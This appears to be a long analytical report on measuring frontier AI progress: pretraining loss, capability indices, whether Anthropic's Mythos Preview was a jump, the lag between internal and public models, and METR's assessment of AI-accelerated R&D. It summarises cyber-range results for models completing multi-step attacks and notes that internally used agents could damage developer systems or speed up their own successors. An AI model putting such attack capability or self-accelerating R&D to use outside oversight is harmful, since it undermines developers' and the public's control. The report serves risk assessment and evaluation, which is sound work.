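For a single developer, the jump enlarges one step, while the steeper slope enlarges *every* later one unless the developer also releases more often.

Developers also don't make the switch at the same time. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 acceleration came only from OpenAI. Anthropic's trend did not accelerate that year, but its slope roughly doubled in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, about a year apart, perhaps for the same reason.

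The scores in the previous section's table partly support this. Anthropic's best score rose about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and about 22 points a year from then to Fable 5 in June 2026. But much of the difference depends on Fable 5. If the second period ends with Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days earlier, the rate is about 16 points a year. With so few models, it can be almost impossible to tell a change of slope from one large step at the end.

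### OpenAI's pretraining figures

Benchmarks measure a model after all its stages of training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which measures the first stage alone. It reports how well OpenAI's models predict text from the company's own code that they didn't see in training.

A language model reads text in fragments called tokens, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If $p_i$ is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, then over $N$ tokens

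log-perplexity $= -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$.

This is the same quantity as the pretraining loss, and lower is better. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero. The third column below converts OpenAI's figures back into a typical probability (a geometric mean), assuming the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
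|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | over 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Model used on open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected lines to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Six months at the new rate bring as much progress as about three and a half years at the old one, so a model released at the end of those six months is about three years ahead of the old trend.

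The ECI shows nothing like that. Between GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, the record score rose about 11 points, only about two months ahead of a trend of 14 points a year. The two measures also differ for the earlier years. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. OpenAI's best ECI score rose 29 points over the same period.

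So how large a step appears depends even more on the metric than on the baseline. OpenAI's largest recorded steps on the ECI came from o1-mini and o1, but a chart of pretraining loss would have missed what made them better. OpenAI acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's capability without lowering its perplexity. Kaplan (2026) makes the same point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also includes Anthropic's loss curve. Loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning.

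### Why pretraining sped up in 2026

The acceleration could mean that AI systems had begun to speed up AI research. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term investment in research and computing, and less to automation, although AI systems contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

A more mundane explanation fits the dates well. In a comment on METR's analysis, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) notes that OpenAI apparently failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman had described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied everything it had learned in the meantime, and then quickly scaled up with computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim this is definitely true, only that other explanations should have to beat it.

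If the account of OpenAI's experience is true, it shows how one training run can take an unusually large step without any breakthrough. Improvements accumulate while a developer cannot use them, and its first successful run combines them. An outsider looking at a chart of that developer's progress would see little change for several years and could easily mistake this for a sign that it had fallen behind.

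Part of the curve's shape may also come from how it was measured. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI didn't correct for the change, the chart understates the progress made in those years and exaggerates the contrast with 2026. thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact, and that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data, but he doubts that this explains the acceleration. A correction for the tokenizer would have to be very large to remove a sevenfold difference.

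Other companies' figures are hard to add because they use different tokenizers and test data. Microsoft is an exception, since it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and has access to OpenAI's test data. It reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

### What loss says about a particular ability

Pachocki argues for the measure by saying that new abilities have repeatedly appeared as loss fell, though he says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level. The curve can therefore be used to predict that new abilities are likely, but not which ones. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* also cites Google DeepMind researchers, who caution that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

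His strongest example is mathematics. OpenAI had tested its models on open problems for more than a year. When it switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, the model began solving them one after another. thezvi accepts the account but questions how much of the improvement is due to the lower log-perplexity, since almost everything about the models was improving at the same time.

A gradual gain in reliability can look like a sudden new ability when a task requires many correct steps in a row. Suppose a proof needs 50 correct steps and the model can't repair a mistake. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes 8% of its proofs. At 99%, it completes 61%. A chain of software exploits has a similar structure. These numbers are only illustrative, because real models can check their work and try again.

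Equal falls in loss may not be equally important, either. Some of the text is inherently unpredictable, so loss has a floor above zero, but nobody knows where it is. If the floor were 0.6, the fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would have removed about a fifth of the avoidable error, while a fall of the same size from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half. An analyst who extends a straight line through the loss figures could then conclude that progress is slowing just as each small fall begins to matter more.

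### How capability grows within a run

Abilities develop gradually in training, as a model's predictions improve during pretraining and its success rates rise during reinforcement learning. Even when an ability depends on a long chain of steps, its success rate has to pass through intermediate values, though it may do so quickly enough that the developer needs closely spaced checkpoints to notice.

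METR's published chart of AECI scores gives a rough indication of how far apart two checkpoints can be. The chart included unnamed internal Anthropic models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two of these shared dates with public models and inferred that each pair came from the same pretrained model. The scores within each pair differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the chart's rate of 29 points a year. The pairing is one commenter's guess about anonymous data, and the difference in scores doesn't include any gains made before the earlier checkpoint.

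A developer can miss the gradual rise even when it saves plenty of checkpoints. Staff may test only the finished model, or use a test that every checkpoint fails until late in the run. A model that has only been pretrained is hard to test on realistic tasks, because it hasn't learned to follow instructions reliably or use tools. Its potential may be there for months before reinforcement learning makes it visible, so a test halfway through pretraining could be falsely reassuring.

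Sometimes the missing piece is a method that nobody has developed yet. According to Pachocki, GPT-4 could already make good use of step-by-step reasoning, which led OpenAI to train models specifically for it. In *An Alien Mind*, he says the first results that convinced his team this training would scale came in mid-2023. When OpenAI released o1-preview more than a year later, the public saw a 5.9-point step on a single day.

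## A worked case: was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

Claude Mythos Preview is a model from early 2026 that Anthropic gave to selected partners but never released to the public. Anthropic called it a step change, while critics who placed it on the public index found it close to the existing trend. Both sides relied largely on the same scores, so their disagreement shows how much the size of a step depends on the choice of baseline, benchmarks and date.

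### The dates, and a second model

Early signs during training suggested that the model would be very strong. In its system card, a published document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic says it was worried enough to hold a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, which it had never done before. An early version passed and went into internal use on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes heavy use inside the company for coding and generating data.

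Outsiders learned about the model in late March, when a misconfigured website system exposed nearly 3,000 of Anthropic's internal documents. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), draft announcements described a new class of model, larger than the company's Opus models and very expensive to run. Anthropic then confirmed it was testing a model it considered "a step change and the most capable we've built to date".

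On 7 April Anthropic published the system card and gave the model to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which companies and open-source developers use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Nine days later the company released Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic publicly admitted Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.8 followed on 28 May, and Anthropic (2026) said that it did not surpass Mythos Preview either.

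Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, was the first generally available model of the new class. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which trusted partners can use with fewer safeguards, but it is a different model from Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June models reports an AECI score of 161.29 for Mythos 5 and 158.91 for the best version of Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview has no general release date, which makes it harder to calculate how early it arrived.

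### Anthropic's slope test

R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview beat the best listed rival on 17 of 18 benchmarks, by a median of 13.1 points on those 17. The scores are Anthropic's own, and nobody had independently verified them. A lead over rivals doesn't show whether the model was ahead of the trend, so Anthropic also tested the trend.

Its AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks. For the trend, it kept only the Claude models that had beaten all their predecessors. It then chose a recent model as a break point, fitted one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and calculated

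slope ratio = later slope / earlier slope.

A ratio of 1 means progress continued at the same rate. Anthropic used three break points and published a range of 1.86 to 4.3. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes on the system card, lists the slopes from its chart in AECI points a year.

| Break point | Earlier slope | Later slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
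| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The earlier slope hardly changes because it is based on years of models, while the later slope is based on very few. If the break is at Opus 4.6, the only model after it is Mythos Preview, which came 61 days later, or about a sixth of a year. An error of one point in that model's score therefore changes the slope by about 6 points a year. Anthropic's 95% interval for Mythos Preview in June ran from 2.7 points below the estimate to 3.9 above it. That uncertainty alone would allow a later slope between about 50 and 90 points a year. The interval is wide because most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy to give a precise estimate of the model's score.

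A slope ratio also can't distinguish a jump from an acceleration. If the latest model scores far above the trend, the second line tilts upwards, even if later models return to the old rate of progress. Anthropic acknowledged that it didn't know whether the steeper trend would continue.

The next three models made a one-off jump look more likely. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were both on the old trend line. Mythos 5 was above it by about as much as Mythos Preview had been, and Anthropic described the result as the old trend "simply shifted up". METR tested Mythos 5 before its release and called it a "roughly on-trend" advance, based partly on extra information from Anthropic. The new class seems to have raised the level of Anthropic's best models without changing how fast they improve.

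### One set of scores, two conclusions

Multiplying the highest ratio, 4.28, by the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview gives more than eight months of progress in two. This is the largest estimate, and it has all the weaknesses of the slope it is based on.

Measuring the model's height above the old trend line is safer. In the system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a single line to its record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it and Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it. At that rate, Mythos Preview was about five months early and Opus 4.7 was less than one month early. If Opus 4.6 was on the line, Anthropic made about seven months of progress in two months. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd uses the same chart to estimate about six months of progress in two.

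The opposing view also relies on these scores. Epoch AI had not published a score for Mythos Preview, so the technology writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's figures to the public ECI. His chart put the model near the industry trend, and the AI critic Gary Marcus took a similar view. Todd gives the outside estimate as about 161 points and says even this is probably a little high. GPT-5.4 Pro had set the record at 158.6 in March. At 14 points a year, a trend line from that score reaches about 160 by 7 April, and one from o1-mini's score in September 2024 reaches a little under 159. A score of 161 would be one or two months ahead of the industry trend.

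A reader of Todd's essay pointed out that the two charts share their underlying data, so Naam's chart does not independently contradict Anthropic's. Most of the difference comes from the baseline, because Anthropic compared the model with earlier Claude models and Naam compared it with models from all developers. Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 on the public index, so a rise to 161 would be a 6-point step for Anthropic, but the first 3.6 points would only bring the company level with GPT-5.4 Pro.

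Anthropic's first chart added to the confusion by mistakenly setting the 130-point mark at the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the original version, which Epoch uses. According to abstatisticalconsulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, Anthropic corrected this in the Opus 4.7 system card. The error affects conversions of the scores to the public index. It doesn't affect the slope ratio or the months ahead, because stretching a scale enlarges the gain and the trend by the same factor.

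The choice of benchmarks is harder to correct for. Todd's best guess is that the AECI includes more programming and more long tasks that use software tools, while mathematics counts for more at the upper end of the ECI. OpenAI was well ahead in mathematics that spring. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, Opus 4.7 scored 32% and OpenAI's March model scored 59%, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* page. An index that relies heavily on such problems will show a smaller lead for any Claude model. Anthropic accepts that a different but equally reasonable set of benchmarks could make Mythos Preview look better or worse.

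The same thing happened with Fable 5. On its own index, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Fable 5 nearly 5 points ahead of GPT-5.5, the best model from any other company. On the ECI, Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by only 0.8 points. Some of the difference between the two leads comes from using the Pro version, which scores about 3 points more than the ordinary GPT-5.5.

### The step at each date

Todd also noted that his two months would become three if the full release took another month. The table below applies this idea to every relevant date, using Anthropic's own trend of 13.6 points a year. The hypothetical third row shows how Mythos Preview would have looked if Anthropic had held it back until June and then released it unchanged.

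| Event | Model | Points above Anthropic's trend | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use, 24 February | Mythos Preview | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Limited release, 7 April | Mythos Preview | 5.8 | 5 |
| Imagined general release, 9 June | Mythos Preview | 3.5 | 3 |
| Actual general release, 9 June | Fable 5 | 5.8 | 5 |

So the same model is three to six and a half months ahead of the trend, depending on the date used. Fable 5 scores 2.4 points higher than Mythos Preview, almost exactly what the trend adds in nine weeks, so its lead in June matches Mythos Preview's in April. An analyst who had only the public releases would estimate the size of Anthropic's step about correctly but date it 15 weeks too late.

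The figure in the first row is probably too high. Staff received an early version in February, and it may have been weaker than the one Anthropic scored. The trend line also uses the release dates of older models. If staff had also used each of those models six weeks before release, a trend line through the internal dates would sit six weeks earlier, and the internal lead would fall back to five months. To measure an internal step, we need internal dates for every model in the series.

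Fable 5 was barely a surprise relative to the industry trend. It scored 162.5 on the public ECI, between zero and about one month ahead of the same two industry lines.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to human research. It interviewed the people responsible, who said they had received no significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic admits that this is its most direct evidence but also the hardest to support in public, because the details are commercially sensitive, though it showed more to outside reviewers.

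Anthropic's second argument is that any AI assistance that sped up the work on Mythos Preview would have come from earlier, weaker models, and that Mythos Preview's own contribution would only show up in its successors. In a staff survey, employees estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that even this would less than double the overall pace of progress, because testing promising ideas still takes computing power. Todd thinks the survey figure is too high. He cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of a 1.6-fold gain in productivity, which Todd expects to speed up progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

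Outsiders put more weight on the model's size. Todd notes that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large. thezvi argues in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Opus 4.7 supports this explanation, because it was a model of the usual size and it fell on the old trend line. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Anthropic may have made its research advance too late to use it in Opus 4.7, and the advance could be what made the larger model practical. Still, size would explain why the trend moved up once and then continued at its old rate, since Anthropic had added a class above Opus and could repeat the effect only by adding another.

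### Hacking skills rose more than general ability

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what it could do in cybersecurity. An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then write an exploit, a program or input that takes advantage of the flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the two skills separately.

For exploits, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into a cybersecurity version of its index. The version of Mythos Preview that partners received in April was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released later the same month, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Here the baseline includes other developers' models, so Anthropic catching up to them can't explain the lead.

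Epoch also found that people had compared GPT-5.5 with two different versions of Mythos Preview. An early checkpoint was about as good as GPT-5.5 at these tasks, and the April version was much better. Based on the two leads and the release dates, the gap between the checkpoints was equal to three to four months of industry progress, though the wide intervals make this estimate very approximate. Anyone who tested only the early checkpoint would have missed a large part of the step.

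The evidence for a jump in finding flaws is weaker. At 21 major organisations, the number of serious flaws disclosed was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. By June it had reached around 1,500 a month, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in usage credits, so they were searching much harder. The security start-up AISLE says that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

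The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured whether AI agents could find and complete a whole attack without help. It ran the tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with a series of weaknesses. On The Last Ones, a range with 32 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, while Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version of Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. As of June, every other model had failed all ten of its attempts on that range.

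The figures for the two Claude models on The Last Ones are not directly comparable, because an average of 16 steps measures how far a model usually gets, not how often it finishes. The completion rate matters more for judging danger, because an attacker whose model gets stuck halfway through a network still needs a human expert, but may not need one if the model can finish. A 6-point rise on a general index can include such a change without looking unusual.

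### METR's time horizon

METR's measurement did not settle the argument about general ability because Mythos Preview was too strong for the test. METR estimated the 50% time horizon of an early version at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The bottom of that range is below the estimate of about 12 hours for the older Opus 4.6.

If time horizons double every three or four months, going from 12 to 16 hours takes one or two months, and going from 12 to 55 hours takes seven to nine. METR's result is therefore compatible with both the modest and the dramatic reading.

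The estimate is unstable because METR has so few long tasks. Its longest takes a skilled person 30 hours, and very few take more than 16, as abstatisticalconsulting notes. To estimate a 50% horizon reliably, METR needs shorter tasks that the model usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. When the model completes most of the longest tasks, a few lucky or unlucky results can move the estimate by many hours. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

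abstatisticalconsulting tried to get around the problem by using the relationship between AECI scores and METR's earlier results. This gave a 50% horizon of 40.3 hours and an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours for Mythos Preview. The first figure is longer than any task in METR's collection. It also isn't independent support for the dramatic reading, because it comes from the AECI score that people were arguing about.

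### How long the lead lasted

OpenAI closed most of the gap within weeks. GPT-5.5 Pro came out in April and scored 161.7 on the public ECI, about the same as the outside estimate for Mythos Preview. By May, GPT-5.5 had also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. That result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the two models could still have differed a lot. Mythos Preview was still ahead of GPT-5.5 on exploit writing and Cooling Tower in June.

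According to The Decoder's report on the March leak, OpenAI had already finished pretraining its next major model, Spud, so it was not simply reacting to Anthropic. Developers who start large training runs at around the same time can match one another quickly even if each takes a big step.

Only OpenAI matched Mythos Preview in a few weeks. Google was much slower, and had still not closed its gap to the leaders at the end of June.

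The public had to wait longer for the hacking ability of Anthropic's models than any of these comparisons suggest. Fable 5 routes cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, so its users got the general improvement in June without most of the new ability to attack software. On CyScenarioBench, which tests complete attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2% and Opus 4.8 in 16.6%.

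I would therefore call Mythos Preview a large step for Anthropic and a small one for the industry's general index.

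## Measuring the release lag and the capability it hides

Anthropic's staff were using a Mythos-class model 15 weeks before the public could. Outsiders know this only because Anthropic published the date internal use began, which developers rarely do. Without such dates, outsiders have to estimate how far a company's internal models are ahead of its released ones by assuming a lag and a rate of improvement, both of which may be changing.

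### Four dates for one model

An analyst can date a model by the end of its training, by broad staff access, by limited outside access or by general release. The end of training is an inexact date, because a developer can give staff one checkpoint while training the next. Some models never get all four dates. Mythos Preview, for example, has no general release date.

The date that matters depends on the harm. A thief can steal a model as soon as a usable checkpoint exists. An AI agent can damage its developer's systems, or speed up work on its own successor, from the day staff start running it. Most criminals can't use a model until it is released. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment, and that testing them just before release therefore doesn't manage the risk adequately.

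A bar chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* shows why one date per model isn't enough. It plots the code contributed per employee each quarter and marks Mythos Preview twice, once for internal access and once for release. A new model should affect employees' output when they get access to it, even if the public doesn't have it yet.

For older models, the end of training is often the only internal date available. Staff usually get access to a model later, so counting from the end of training tends to overstate the release lag.

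### From a lag to a gap

If a developer's models improve at $g$ points a year, and each reaches the public $L$ months after staff get it, then on average

internal–public gap $= g \times L/12$.

At 15 points a year, a three-month release lag hides 3.75 points of progress. If growth doubles to 30 points a year, the same lag hides 7.5 points, so the developer's staff are twice as far ahead of its customers.

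The right value of $g$ depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* compares the 90% acceleration in the ECI with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons from October 2024.

The formula gives an average gap that may not occur on any actual day, because models arrive one at a time. Suppose a developer's models improve by 15 points a year and its staff get a new one every six months. Each model is then 7.5 points better than the last. If the public gets each model three months after staff do, the gap is 7.5 points for three months and zero for the next three, which averages 3.75 points.

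Now suppose growth is 30 points a year and a new model arrives every two months, again with a lag of three months. Each step is 5 points. When staff get a 105-point model, the best public model is still at 95, because the 100-point model won't be released for another month. That release cuts the gap from 10 points to 5, and a month later staff get a 110-point model and the gap is 10 again. The gap never closes, because the developer always has a newer model by the time it releases one.

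With regular releases, the widest gap is the size of one step times $L/P$ (rounded up to a whole number), where $P$ is the number of months between new internal models. More frequent models make each step smaller, as with the industry curve, but they don't reduce the average gap, which shrinks only if the lag shortens or growth slows.

### Lags from 2021 to 2024

The best-known case is GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022, according to its system card, and released seven months later, on 14 March 2023. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on a GPT-3.5 model in November 2022, it had already had GPT-4 for about three months. Some outsiders also used GPT-4 before its release without knowing it. Microsoft confirmed on release day that its Bing chatbot, which it had opened to testers five weeks earlier, ran on GPT-4.

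The seven-month lag hid the whole difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, however large that was, because OpenAI released nothing in between that closed the gap. Multiplying the lag by the industry's rate before April 2024, 8 points a year, would instead put the gap at a little under 5 points.

Google waited much longer. In May 2021 it announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, which staff could talk to. It opened its public chatbot, Bard, in March 2023, using a lighter version of LaMDA. That is a lag of about 22 months, counted from the announcement rather than from when staff got access. OpenAI had released GPT-4 by the time Bard opened, so the lag didn't mean Google was 22 months ahead. A long lag gives a company a lead only if rivals don't release something as good in the meantime.

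The evidence on Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a passing remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he wrote that the company had trained the model nine to twelve months earlier, which means between about late January and late April 2024. Anthropic released the model on 20 June, about two to five months after training it. Amodei didn't say when staff began using it, and he may have meant the updated version that Anthropic released under the same name in October, in which case the wait was longer.

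These cases don't make a trend line. Their starting points differ, and they became known because somebody happened to mention a date.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published much better evidence on 5 November 2026 in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's internal progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. Its staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) estimates that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people.

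They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, figures for training compute and headcount, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about fifteen key employees, but not about the most sensitive topics. Anthropic withheld a few items altogether.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models: Model 2, which finished training in July; Model 3, which finished in August or September; and Model 4, which finished in September or October. These codenames were invented for METR's use. The data also included a model from 2022 that Anthropic never released.

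METR mainly measured the growth of Anthropic's AECI scores. It estimates that they have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR describes this as roughly two years of historical progress in one year. The confidence interval corresponds to a range of 18 months to nearly three years.

The estimate also depends on the method. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understate how good its models were, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the early scores are too low, part of the measured acceleration is an artifact.

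METR's staff then combined the scores with everything else they had seen. Most of those on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that rate. Some of the team disagreed. METR had thought beforehand that a clear acceleration would be surprising, because research gets harder over time and progress depends heavily on adding compute.

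### One jump or a sustained acceleration

The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a public model, reported an acceleration of 1.7 before METR's study. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

The revision from 1.7 to 1.9 looks minor, but thezvi says that with the internal models on the chart, one can no longer argue that there was one step at Mythos and that progress otherwise continued at the old rate. He was sceptical of that argument but thought it valid for someone looking only at the public models.

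A calculation shows how the two series can lead to different conclusions. Anthropic's old trend was 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it in April 2026. Suppose this gap came from a single jump halfway through the year that began in October 2025, and that the year's models were spread evenly. A straight line fitted to those models would rise about 8.7 points a year faster than the old trend, because it would tilt to fit the models on both sides of the jump. The new slope would be about 1.6 times the old one. A single jump can therefore produce nearly all of the 1.7 ratio in the Haiku system card, and 1.6 also falls inside METR's interval.

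The two accounts make different predictions about what follows the jump. The table below compares these predictions, using the old trend line as zero.

| Date | Points above the old trend after one jump | Points above the old trend if growth rose to 1.9 times in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2026 | 5.8 | 6 |
| 9 June 2026 | 5.8 | 8 |
| End of October 2026 | 5.8 | 13 |

The accounts agree in April and differ by less than 3 points in June, which is within the error of a typical AECI score. Anthropic's June model matched the single-jump prediction. By the end of October the accounts are 7 points apart. Distinguishing them therefore requires models that finished training between July and October, and Anthropic's best models from those months were internal.

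Public scores could keep rising at the old rate while internal scores accelerate, but only if the lag is getting longer or the released models are not the best ones. If internal scores grow at $g$ points a year and the lag lengthens by $r$ months every month, public scores grow at $g(1-r)$ points a year. AECI scores on METR's chart have been rising at about 29 points a year. For public scores to rise at 13.6 points a year, the lag would have to lengthen by about half a month every month, which adds up to more than two months between June and the end of October. That is a large increase, though not absurd for a company that held back several of its newest models that summer and autumn.

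Released and unreleased models also have to be dated the same way. Otherwise, an analyst who adds internal models to a public series will find some acceleration even where none exists. For example, a developer's models might improve at a constant rate and reach the public two months after training. If the analyst plots an old model by its release date and a new, unreleased one by the end of its training, two training runs that ended twelve months apart will appear only ten months apart, and progress will look 1.2 times as fast as it was. This effect is too small to explain a doubling, but it is as large as the difference between 1.7 and 1.9.

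### How much of the speed-up is AI

METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out the simplest explanation for the acceleration. It attributes most of the present acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research. Infobae reports METR's best guess as about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. METR thinks other causes played a large part in the late 2025 acceleration, which fits Anthropic's claim that human research produced the gains in Mythos Preview.

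If the pace of progress doubled from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. AI therefore raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7 rather than doubling it.

Anthropic's employees gave far higher numbers. In informal Slack polls in October, those who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

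The polls and the doubling can be reconciled. Suppose half the work of improving a model goes 12 times as fast and the other half, such as waiting for experiments to run, doesn't speed up. The whole then takes 54% as long as before, so progress is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the first half took no time, progress would be only twice as fast. The one-half share is only an illustration, and METR doesn't give the real figure.

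METR's interviewees say AI currently mostly assists human researchers and does little of the important work alone, though they see signs that this will change soon. METR also found no bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would clearly stop progress over the next twelve months, but it isn't confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

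### The evidence that readers cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions and say where they depended on missing material. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of the bottlenecks and forecasts for future models.

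The AECI result is the part of the case that Anthropic allowed METR to show. thezvi infers that the full case is stronger. That may be true, but METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. It admits that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

METR lists reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. The AECI relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other tasks. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a normal rate look like an acceleration. But some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and the AECI has sometimes risen less than the models' effect on real work.

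Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly too easy for its best models, and the problem extends to public models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published two weeks after the Anthropic study, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's tests of public models and warned that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Bot Mutiny highlights two further disclosures. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion about it. And one member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models.

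### What Anthropic had said

Anthropic's own statements over the previous three months were more cautious. In its public Risk Report in August, it acknowledged that AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported at the time that the company had become less sure of this because its most concrete tests no longer captured the models' improvement.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private report's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

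A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of 15 July, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. In a passage quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR says the public report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time.

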